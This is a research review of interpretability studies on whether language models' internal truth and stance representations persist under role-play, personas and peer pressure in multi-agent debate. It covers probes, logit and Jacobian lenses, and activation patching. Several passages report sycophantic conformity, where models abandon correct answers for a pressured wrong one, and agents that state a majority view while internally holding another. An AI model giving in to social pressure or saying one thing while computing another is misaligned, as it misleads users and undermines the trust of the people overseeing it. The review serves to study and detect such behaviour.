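In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that something stable persists when a model plays a role. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected 8,916 responses. They then placed the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer under the same character prompt. A linear probe they had trained on elementary facts, including cases where the correct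 answer conflicts with an instruction, could still separate the two. The model's activations therefore distinguished what the default assistant would call true, even when the prompt would normally lead the model to say the opposite.

Whether the model is role-playing or changing its beliefs also depends on how belief is defined. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it true. In their experiments with competing answers, amplifying one answer's representation steered the final choice 67% to 85% of the time. By their definition, if a debater's factuality representations guided its replies, its beliefs would switch with its role, and "role-play" and "change of belief" would describe the same event. However, Lampinen and colleagues read their main factuality scores after the answer had been supplied,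 so those activations cannot have caused that answer. They also say that asking the question may alter the role the model is playing.

### Did the direction ever track truth?

A second rival explanation is that the direction tracks something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. The swing might then be no evidence of how the model represents facts.

This worry is well founded for truth probes in general. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on data in which truth conflicted with another property. In one test, worked examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely. In another, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of their three tests. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that sentences in the context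 that should have no bearing on a claim often changed the probe's output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to assess truth changes the direction that a probe learns.

A model may still have a general truth direction even if a probe fails on new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts within fiction. The probes transferred well among these, but did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so there was a general direction that training on a single domain had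 not found.

The opposite-day control used by Lampinen and colleagues guards against the simplest form of this objection. On opposite day, the false answer is both more likely and obedient to the instruction, so a direction fitted on both ordinary and opposite-day contexts can hardly be tracking likelihood or obedience alone. But a speaker on opposite day still knows the real answers while saying false things, so the speaker's beliefs match the truth in both contexts. A direction for "true according to the character now speaking" would therefore also pass the control, yet its output would change with the speaker in the argument, where the two characters believe different things.

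Von Klinski and colleagues built their third test around this distinction. The system prompt gives a character a false private belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves open whether the character will voice it. A direction that tracks truth should give the same reading with or without the belief, while one that tracks the character's opinion should flip when the belief is added. Running this test on the factuality direction would show whether it tracks truth or the character's opinion. If it tracks the opinion, the role-play account of the model would be right, and "factuality" would be the wrong label for the direction.

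### Settled facts and disputed claims

These studies seem to disagree about whether adopting a persona changes a model's readings of truth. The kind of claim may partly explain this. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth and morality probes on Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, using part of a set of 9,192 uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia topics and part of a set of 8,000 everyday actions. They then told the model in one sentence to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. On held-out statements of the same kinds, accuracy stayed high under both personas, though one probe fell from 97% to 88%.

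On controversial material, the same probes gave opposite readings under opposed personas. With no persona, an ordinary linear probe gave factual claims that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of 86% of being true. That median rose to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. For moral positions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. One of the probes used only the model's vectors for words such as "true" and "incorrect", so the flips are unlikely to come from a quirk of the training statements. The controversial set covered 12 factual and 30 moral topics, which makes this much broader evidence than one script about consciousness, although the model had no opponent.

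Kozlowski and colleagues also saw the change in the model's representations of ordinary words. With no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), and words nearer "conservative" tended to be nearer "good" under the conservative persona (0.79). The persona instruction seems to rearrange many concepts together. Seven other models gave similar results.

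The falsehoods in the other two role-play studies, such as a flat Earth or the luminiferous aether, contradict settled science. A model's training data contains a great deal of text that treats them as errors, which may keep its representation of them stable whatever part it plays. On machine consciousness, abortion or free tuition, the data contains confident writing on both sides. The same is true of chakras, which many texts describe as real. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in their prompts, probes and context length. Someone could test it by putting settled and disputed claims into the same debate and reading both with the same probe.

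Role-play is the best supported account for settled facts, because the model's ordinary answer can still be read while it plays a part. The evidence is weaker for disputed questions. No one has shown that the model keeps a stable view as it switches sides, and it may not have a firm view in the first place. Most topics suitable for opposed pairs are disputed.

### What the swing leaves out

The margin measures how the model represents answers to factual questions, but not the opponent's view. When the margin turns positive for the anti side, the model might still represent the pro side's position along some other direction, or it might no longer represent it at all. The margin would look the same in both cases, and a script whose speakers always disagree could not have distinguished them.

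The swing in the readings also doesn't show that the model represents the two sides separately, because one shared setting that flipped whenever the speaker changed would make the readings alternate just as clearly. To learn more, a researcher needs a second measurement at the same moment, such as a probe for what the other debater would answer, tested on dialogues where the two debaters sometimes agree.

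### Probes trained outside the dialogue

Results so far suggest that a probe trained on short, clean statements can mislead researchers when they apply it to a debate. The probe's direction may flip, so that it gives confident but wrong readings. These are harder to notice than the noisy readings of a probe that has only lost accuracy.

Checking the probe on general knowledge will not show whether its readings reverse on the topic under debate. In the studies by Lampinen et al. and Kozlowski et al., readings on ordinary facts stayed largely accurate in the same contexts where readings on the disputed topic reversed. The check has to use the topic under debate, with the model in each role.

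The format of a conversation, like the roles in it, can make a probe fail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes on single requests to detect missing information, then applied them to conversations where the details arrive over several turns. In three of four models, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, so some ranked examples backwards. Probes trained on conversation turns reached about 0.93. However, a model that used only features of the experimental design, such as turn number and context length, predicted the labels even better within a given turn. Training on dialogue improves a probe's score partly by giving it new shortcuts, so the text and design baselines are still needed.

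*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar failure. A probe trained on three-line reconstructions of group conversations did little better than chance on the complete conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that activation probes performed poorly on long contexts and multi-turn data.

The direct remedy is to train the probe on debates that include both roles and both stances. Ying and colleagues' results support mixing several contexts in training, because they found a general direction only when the probe had to work in all of them. The data should also include cases where the truth, the most likely answer and the current speaker's opinion differ from one another.

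Another approach is to limit what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models play honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They found the three directions along which the characters' average activations varied most, and trained probes on coordinates along those directions instead of the full activation vector. The probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly, though some lost accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on. The experiments covered deception and sycophancy, not stance. In a debate, such coordinates might capture the character being played but miss whatever the model keeps constant across characters.

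## Testing whether an agent that gives in has changed internally

An agent assigned to oppose free tuition may end the debate supporting it, as often happens in free dialogue. The transcript shows that the agent's statements changed, but not whether its internal computation did. Social psychologists distinguish compliance, in which a person says what the group says, from acceptance, in which the person comes to agree. The corresponding question for a model is whether the computation that led to its first answer still occurs while it states the second.

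Two studies published in October 2026 address this question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the old position in agents that had given in. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues studied when and how another agent's message produces the new position.

### Why the answer is a poor place to look

The obvious test is to read the activations where the agent states its new answer and check for the old one. Ni and Zou tried this first, with multiple-choice questions, but their readout failed a positive control. In the control, a coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the researchers knew that the stated and preferred letters differed. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Among agents that had given in, it ranked the original letter first in only about 6%. Because the readout missed the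 known difference in the control, this low rate cannot rule out that the agents still preferred their original answers and had not been sincerely persuaded.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that a model's internal signal for the correct answer can reverse under pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 questions that it could answer correctly alone, each preceded by three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. It switched to the wrong answer on 76% of them. A linear probe trained to read the correct letter from activations recorded without pressure was right only 19% of the time at the last layer under pressure, below the 25% expected from guessing.

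Activation patching placed the change in layers 14 to 18 of 32. Copying activations from the unpressured run into the pressured run from layer 18 onward restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer. Late patches nearly always restore the answer because the copied activations already contain it, so the depth at which recovery begins is the informative result. Two further interventions suggested that pressure suppresses features active in ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

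This is evidence of an internal change, but only in the answer the model is about to give, because activations close to the output have to reflect that answer. Ni and Zou therefore examined something that the agent's original answer depends on but that never appears in its output.

### Reading words from the middle layers

They used two "lenses", which translate activations into words. Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labeled examples. To score the next token, a model rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to the vector h at an earlier layer:

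logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that applying it to GPT-2's middle layers often produced sensible guesses, such as "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". The method works because each layer adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout. It is less reliable in earlier layers, where a model may represent the same feature differently, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

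The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. It comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose a researcher nudges the vector at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts any small nudge into the resulting shift. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

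J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The lens multiplies the vector by J before the final step:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)).

If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, the two can give different scores. For example, suppose a middle layer stores "Spain" as (3, 0), but the output row for "Spain" is (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Spain" a score of 3×0 + 0×1 = 0. If later layers usually move the first number into the second position, J turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score is 3.

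Averaging over many prompts shows what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one context. In a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

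### A premise that no one states

Ni and Zou used questions of the same two-step kind. "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" requires a middle term, Spain, which they call the bridge. The experiment had four steps:

1. The agent completes the statement alone and answers "Madrid".
2. Three scripted peers each give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", which is the right answer to another question with a different bridge (Italy).
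3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again, with its earlier answer still in view.
4. At the last token before the second answer, the researchers read the residual stream with both lenses and look for "Spain".

The tests used only facts the model knew, meaning it could complete each step and the combined statement. These facts made up 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595, depending on the model. Between 476 and 668 test items per model reached the second round.

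The score is the share of readings in which the bridge ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for a control bridge from an unrelated question. It is averaged over a chosen range of layers. The top 100 tokens make up less than 0.1% of each model's vocabulary. A score of 0.24 means that the original bridge's share was, on average, 24 percentage points higher than the control's.

The researchers preregistered the study. Before collecting a model's test data, they used development questions with different bridges to fix its layers, question categories and hypotheses. The rules for choosing layers changed between models. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they chose layers where the J-lens had outperformed the logit lens on development questions, so the comparison for those models tests only whether that advantage persists when agents give in. For Gemma, they chose layers without looking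 at the logit lens and predicted that the two lenses would not differ.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Original bridge, J-lens | Original bridge, logit lens | Peers' bridge, J-lens, above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

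In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the premise of their own answer. Llama's score was statistically above zero but negligible. In Gemma agents that gave in, the J-lens clearly read more than the logit lens, contrary to the prediction.

The gap between the lenses depends partly on the cutoff. When the researchers directly compared the ranks of the original bridge and the control, the J-lens placed the original higher in all four models, but the logit lens did so about equally well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. With a cutoff of 10 tokens instead of 100, the J-lens score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the others, because the premise was present but rarely near the top of the list.

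The score was also lower when an agent gave in than when its peers agreed with it. On the same questions, it fell to 89% of its value with agreeing peers in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. So something inside the agents changed. But the decline doesn't measure persuasion, because in Qwen3.6-27B and Llama the score fell about as far when a peer only mentioned another bridge and the agent kept its answer.

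The last column of the table shows how much more strongly agents that gave in represented the bridge behind the peers' answer than agents that had only seen that answer mentioned. Ni and Zou do not claim that the agents that gave in had worked out a premise for their new answer, because most of the peers' answers fit many bridges. Only answers that are capital cities point to a single bridge, the country, and in three of the models no agent gave in on a capital city question. The evidence comes mainly from questions such as which country a person's birth city is in, where the bridge is the city, so the Sagrada Familia example is not typical.

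### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

An agent that has written "Madrid" might recover "Spain" from that word. To test this, Ni and Zou preregistered two further conditions. In one, they replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)". In the other, the agent answered for the first time after hearing the peers.

| Model | Gave in: answer visible | Gave in: hidden | Gave in: absent | Original bridge: hidden | Original bridge: absent |
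|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The bridge was readable in all four models, so an agent can compute it from the question alone. This overturns the first result for Llama, whose score was near zero only when its own earlier answer was visible. The researchers had also predicted that answering earlier would strengthen the bridge, but this held only for Gemma.

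The effect on behavior was even larger. Qwen3.5-4B had seemed the firmest of the four, but it gave in on 89% of questions when its first answer was hidden, so most of its resistance depended on having that answer in the transcript. Jang and colleagues similarly found that agents hold a policy position largely because they can read their own earlier speeches.

### Does the premise still affect the answer?

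A premise that can be read from an agent's internals may not influence its answer. Ni and Zou therefore took agents that had given in and added the J-lens direction for the original bridge at the last token before the answer, one layer at a time. They then checked whether the most likely next token belonged to the original answer.

At the best strength, this happened in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when the direction for an unrelated bridge was used. In Gemma, the direction for the original bridge worked in at most 4% of cases, no better than the control, and in Llama it never worked. The method was sound, because adding the direction for the original answer restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases across the four models.

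These results are exploratory, and the researchers picked the best strength after seeing them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the uncertainty ranges for the original and control bridges meet. Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, but pushing along it had no effect. Gemma's bridge may not affect the answer, or the model may use it in a way that one direction at one token does not capture.

Several other parts of the program failed or were uninformative. The researchers planned an extension to questions whose bridge is a person, but never ran it because it did not meet their criteria in development. They also preregistered the hypothesis that the original bridge would be stronger when peers stated it and attacked only the second step. The data supported this wherever they could test it, but the peers had written the bridge into the transcript, and exposure to it alone predicts the same result.

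The readout also failed to improve group decisions. In free debates among three copies of a model, the researchers counted each agent's "latent vote", the candidate answer that the J-lens ranked best. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, latent votes were no more accurate than stated answers in any of the models (0.71 against 0.76 for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). In later rounds, Qwen3.6-27B's stated accuracy fell sharply while its latent votes held steady, but most of its agents had switched to answers that no peer had given, which the researchers could not explain.

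Free debate did produce some silent dissent. In Llama, 29 agents started with the right answer and then adopted a peer's wrong one, but they still represented the original bridge, with a score of 0.20. The other models had too few such agents to analyze.

### A represented premise, not a belief

Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but specify that "dissent" refers to a represented premise, not a belief. One reason is that the question supplies the premise. Any model that reads about the Sagrada Familia may compute "Spain", whatever it concludes about the capital. Even an agent that had come to accept that Spain's capital is Rome would need to compute "Spain" to reach that answer.

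Although a high score for the original bridge is evidence that the premise is present, a score near zero is not evidence that the agent has abandoned it. In a control, a coordinator told every agent to state the wrong answer's bridge regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. The agents had been given no reason to change their minds, yet the original bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. An agent told what to say may not work out its own answer.

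The case for calling this compliance is strongest in the two Qwen models, where the old premise could still be read and could bring back the old answer. Even there, the evidence shows only that part of the original computation remained usable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) describes a related separation, in which a model can represent and even state a correct verdict on a proposed answer without that verdict affecting its final answer.

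### One partner instead of three

The main tests used three unanimous peers. A single peer that asserted a wrong answer led 0% to 10% of agents to give in. Adding peers did not always make agents give in more often. Gemma gave in to three peers in 25% of cases and to five in 8%.

Other studies also find that a single speaker usually has a limited effect on factual answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average across 23 models, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8%. A forceful user can have a larger effect. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, Llama changed 44% of its answers when one user aggressively asserted the wrong answer. Model size may also matter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with 27 billion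 parameters or more rarely followed even a unanimous wrong majority, doing so more than 20% of the time in only two of 36 combinations of model and task.

A two-party version of *Silent Dissent* would therefore have few cases to measure. With 500 known facts, only 50 agents would give in at a 10% rate, and many of their questions would share a bridge. At a 2% rate, only 10 would give in. The researcher could start with more facts, let the partner give reasons, or hide the agent's earlier answer, but each change would alter the situation under study. The three-peer results cannot substitute for a two-party result, because the few agents that yield to one partner may be those that were least sure to begin with.

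Debates about facts can supply a hidden middle term for a lens to detect, but agents rarely change sides in them. In policy debates, agents often leave their assigned side when they have only one partner, but a question such as free tuition has no such middle term.

### When the new answer becomes fixed

Batra and colleagues asked at what point an agent's new answer becomes predictable, rather than looking for the old position. Three copies of a model answered each question, read one another's responses, and answered again for three rounds. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, values and safety, and 700 of them, including those on public policy, had no reference answer. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B.

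The comparison is a matched reflection control, in which each agent gets the same number of turns but sees only the question and its own previous response. This control is similar to the sealed monologues of Jang and colleagues.

Agents often change their answers to knowledge questions too without seeing a peer's answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers to questions on which the group disagreed, and 37% changed without seeing any peer's answer. Of those that did not change, 29% adopted a peer's answer after being shown the peers' answers. The rate of change without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. This rate also depends on the wording of the request. On another question set, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

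To find out when the new answer becomes fixed, Batra and colleagues selected responses in which an agent changed its answer. They cut off the agent's written reasoning at various points, including before its first word, and forced it to choose an option. If the option it chose before any reasoning matched its final written answer, they counted the change as committed at reading.

| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, reflection |
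|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many cases where an agent changes its position in debate, it chooses the new position before it writes its explanation. A researcher who reads "my partner's point about taxpayers has convinced me" should not assume that the model reached its new position through the reasoning that follows. Part of the difference from reflection is expected, because a reflecting agent receives no new message and has little besides its own reasoning to change its answer.

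Two controls on Qwen tested whether the timing of the forced choice explained the gap between debate and reflection. With neutral filler as long as the agent's reasoning, the gap was 47 points. With reasoning the model had written for another question, it shrank to 4.6 points, and Batra and colleagues conclude that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from reflection, where the match rate rose from 22% to 48%, while the debate rate fell only from 65% to 53%. Many of the questions have just two options, so if irrelevant text made the model drop its old answer, it would often choose the new one by default. This could also explain part of the debate rate.

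### The argument, the answer and the author

A peer's message contains both an answer and an argument for it. Batra and colleagues separated them by showing the agent only the final-answer lines, or only the text without those lines. They measured the effect with the adoption margin,

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the peer's. On Qwen, the bare answer raised the margin by 0.59 and the argument by 1.31. In terms of odds, the answer made Y about 1.8 times as likely relative to X as before, and the argument about 3.7 times. The argument's share of the summed effects was 69% on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On values questions it was between 66% and 70% in all three models.

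This suggests that agents do more than copy a label, but an argument for free tuition usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line, so some of its effect may come from the answer it implies. The sum of the two effects matched the full message's effect on Qwen, fell short of it on Llama and exceeded it on Gemma. In Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments, showing the peers' reasoning along with their answers raised the share of changed answers only from 47% to 51%. Those experiments did not test reasoning alone, so the studies don't directly conflict.

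The same text also affects an agent differently depending on its stated author. Batra and colleagues swapped the text labelled as the agent's own last opinion with the text labelled as a disagreeing peer's, keeping the wording of both. The margin moved toward whichever text carried the "own" label, by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the "own" label and its text together to another place in the prompt changed the margin by about 0.03 at most.

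The chat format alone can make an agent seem to change its mind. When Kumarappan and Mujoo moved the three models' arguments from a user message into assistant turns, the share of answers that switched rose from 76% to 98%. With deliberately weak arguments, it rose from 30% to 93%. The agent may therefore be staying consistent with text that the format presents as its own, a possibility that needs separate tests.

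A description of the peer can be readable from a model's activations and still have little effect. A direction in Qwen's activations distinguished a peer introduced as a professor from an ordinary member of the public with an AUROC of 0.85, but this status moved the margin by only 0.08, compared with 0.56 for the peer's stated track record.

### Blocking the path from the peer's message

Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message reaches the decision. They blocked later tokens from attending to the message by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, and compared the result with replacing the message with neutral filler. A value of 100% means that blocking attention removed as much of the message's influence as replacing it did.

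Blocking every later token from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers read values above 100% as "all of the effect". Some influence remains in Qwen because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry context forward in a running summary, which an attention mask cannot block. Tracing influence only through attention would miss about a fifth of it in this model.

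Blocking only the final token, where the model makes its choice, removed a much smaller share of the peer's influence. The model picks up most of that influence at tokens between the message and the decision, then passes it on. Blocking an equally long part of the agent's own previous response made the peer more influential, by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so a general loss of context does not explain the effect. This increase is consistent with the agent's earlier words acting as an anchor.

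### What follows from each study

*Silent Dissent* supports the claim that an agent can state the majority's answer while still computing a premise of its own. *Who Convinced Whom?* supports the claim that another agent's message often determines the new answer before the agent writes any reasoning. Both could be true of the same agent, which could settle on "Rome" as soon as it reads its peers' messages while "Spain" remains readable in its middle layers.

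Neither result distinguishes compliance from acceptance, because a good argument and a social cue could each settle the agent's answer as it reads. The forced choice that Batra and colleagues measured is also an output, so it has the same weakness as the letter readout that Ni and Zou abandoned.

On questions about public policy and moral trade-offs, this readout changed 15 to 20 points more often than the written answer on Qwen. Much of that movement is probably instability in the readout rather than a sign that agents were more persuaded than they admitted, because the readout changed up to 19 points less in debate than when agents reflected alone.

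### Using these controls in a fixed-stance dialogue

A reflection run is the easiest control to adopt, since the tuition opposer only has to argue alone for the same number of turns. A second control keeps the partner's messages but doesn't attribute them to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that repeated text accounted for most of the effect. They had six small models answer a question and then inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when no speaker was named, 57.4% when the lines were labelled "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts. When simply asked to check, the models abandoned 10.3%.

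Suppose that 30 of 200 opposers in debates change sides under reflection, 80 do when they read the supporter's arguments as unattributed text, and 90 do when a partner makes those arguments. The arguments then account for about 50 changes and the partner's presence for about 10. These differences between totals don't identify which agents changed because of the partner. To find that out, the researcher has to run all three conditions from the same point in each dialogue, as Hao and colleagues did, and repeat them to allow for random variation.

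The researcher can also make the agent choose a side right after the partner's message, before the agent replies, and delete the question afterwards. This shows whether the agent changes sides before it states its reasons. In a parallel run, the researcher can hide the agent's earlier speeches to measure how much its firmness depends on having them in its context. In a model with full attention, the researcher can also block access to the partner's messages. If the agent still changes sides, it was probably not responding to its partner.

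Researchers need a positive control before they use a stance probe to claim that an agent has silently kept its position. They can tell some agents assigned to oppose free tuition to argue for it from the fifth turn onward, whatever they think, so that the assigned and stated positions differ by design. If the probe detects only the stated position, it cannot reveal hidden disagreement in agents that gave in. If it still detects the original stance, researchers can use it on those agents, although a failure to detect that stance in them would remain ambiguous.

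The probe also needs a suitable baseline. Batra and colleagues found that directions fitted to shuffled labels could still separate moral questions from knowledge questions in debate activations, because the activations vary strongly with topic. At Qwen's best layer, a tenth of these directions had an AUROC above 0.93. A probe that scored 0.85 at that layer would be well above the usual baseline of 0.5 but below at least a tenth of the directions fitted to shuffled labels.

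## Intervening to test whether a representation is used and whose it is

Even an accurate probe cannot show whether a model uses its partner's stance or keeps track of who holds it. To test this, researchers alter the activations and see how the output changes.

### Readable in one place, used in another

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies an image model that counts objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of token flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A stance could likewise be easiest to read at a layer where it no longer affects the model's output.

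Even at a single layer, a probe may rely on features that the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The study ranked the features by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe used.

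A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the directions that encode bracket nesting depth had little effect on small transformers, but interventions inside the attention components showed that these directions help determine where the models attend. An intervention can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B because earlier research had found a direction there that changes the model's answers. If a probe's direction doesn't change the answers, the probe has missed a usable direction.

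### Inferring a partner's expertise

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) extends the question to dialogue. Its corpus, ExpertCollab, contains multi-turn conversations about planning research between personas that a model plays at four levels of expertise. The studied model has to infer its partner's expertise gradually, whereas a debater usually states its stance outright.

Linear probes decoded the partner's expertise most accurately in the early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then patched in the difference between levels of expertise at various depths and measured the effect on a fixed readout in a late layer. The patch barely changed the readout at the layer where the probes did best. Past the midpoint, the same difference reached the readout almost completely, and its effect was more than ten times as large.

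The transition appeared at the same early layer with a content-matched random control and with a diagnostic that needs no probe. An attribute stated outright in the input stayed readable throughout the network, so the loss of accuracy was not a general failure of probes in later layers.

These results do not settle whether the model ordinarily acts on its partner's expertise. Past the midpoint, probes could barely detect expertise in normal runs, so a patch there may insert information that the model would not normally represent at that point. A late patch also passes through fewer layers before the readout, so its effect is more likely to survive. Even then, a change in a late-layer readout may not change the model's reply. The study used one model and one synthetic corpus, and the researchers call it an initial demonstration. Still, it gives a good reason to try patching a stance at other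 layers besides the one with the most accurate probe.

There is more direct evidence that models use opinions stated by others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes early attention heads that carry a misleading opinion from the prompt. Switching off any one of these heads made the model's answers substantially more accurate when the prompt contained the opinion, and only slightly less accurate when it did not. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. However, a head could carry "the answer is B" without carrying information about who said it.

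### How a model ties a belief to its holder

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct connects beliefs to characters in very short stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

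While reading the story, the model cannot know which question will follow. According to Prakash and colleagues, it therefore stores a label next to each piece of information and keeps a copy of the label elsewhere. When a question needs the information, attention matches the two copies and fetches it. They call this a lookback. In the story it works as follows:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
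2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", whose vector now ties all three together.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token. Attention finds the drink stored with matching marks and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. Attention uses that mark to find the word itself and brings "coffee" to the last token.

The best evidence is a patch that produces an unexpected answer. The researchers wrote another story with new drinks, in which Carla and her cup come first and she fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the vector at the last token from this run into the original one. The model should say "tea" if the vector already contained the word, but if it contained only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say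 "beer".

Both outcomes occurred, depending on the layer. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, while patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". "Beer" is not the right answer in either story, so the patch that produced it cannot simply have copied an answer from one story to the other. Further patches located the marks on the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34, and the combined marks on the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

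If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model can also answer for Bob. It then seems to use another lookback, which starts from the sentence about who sees whom. Between layers 24 and 31, patching worked only when it covered both that sentence and the later tokens, probably because the two copies of a label must match and changing only one breaks the connection. Patching a partner's stance could fail for the same reason.

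Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results. All the experiments used stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they show how it reaches correct answers but not how it makes mistakes.

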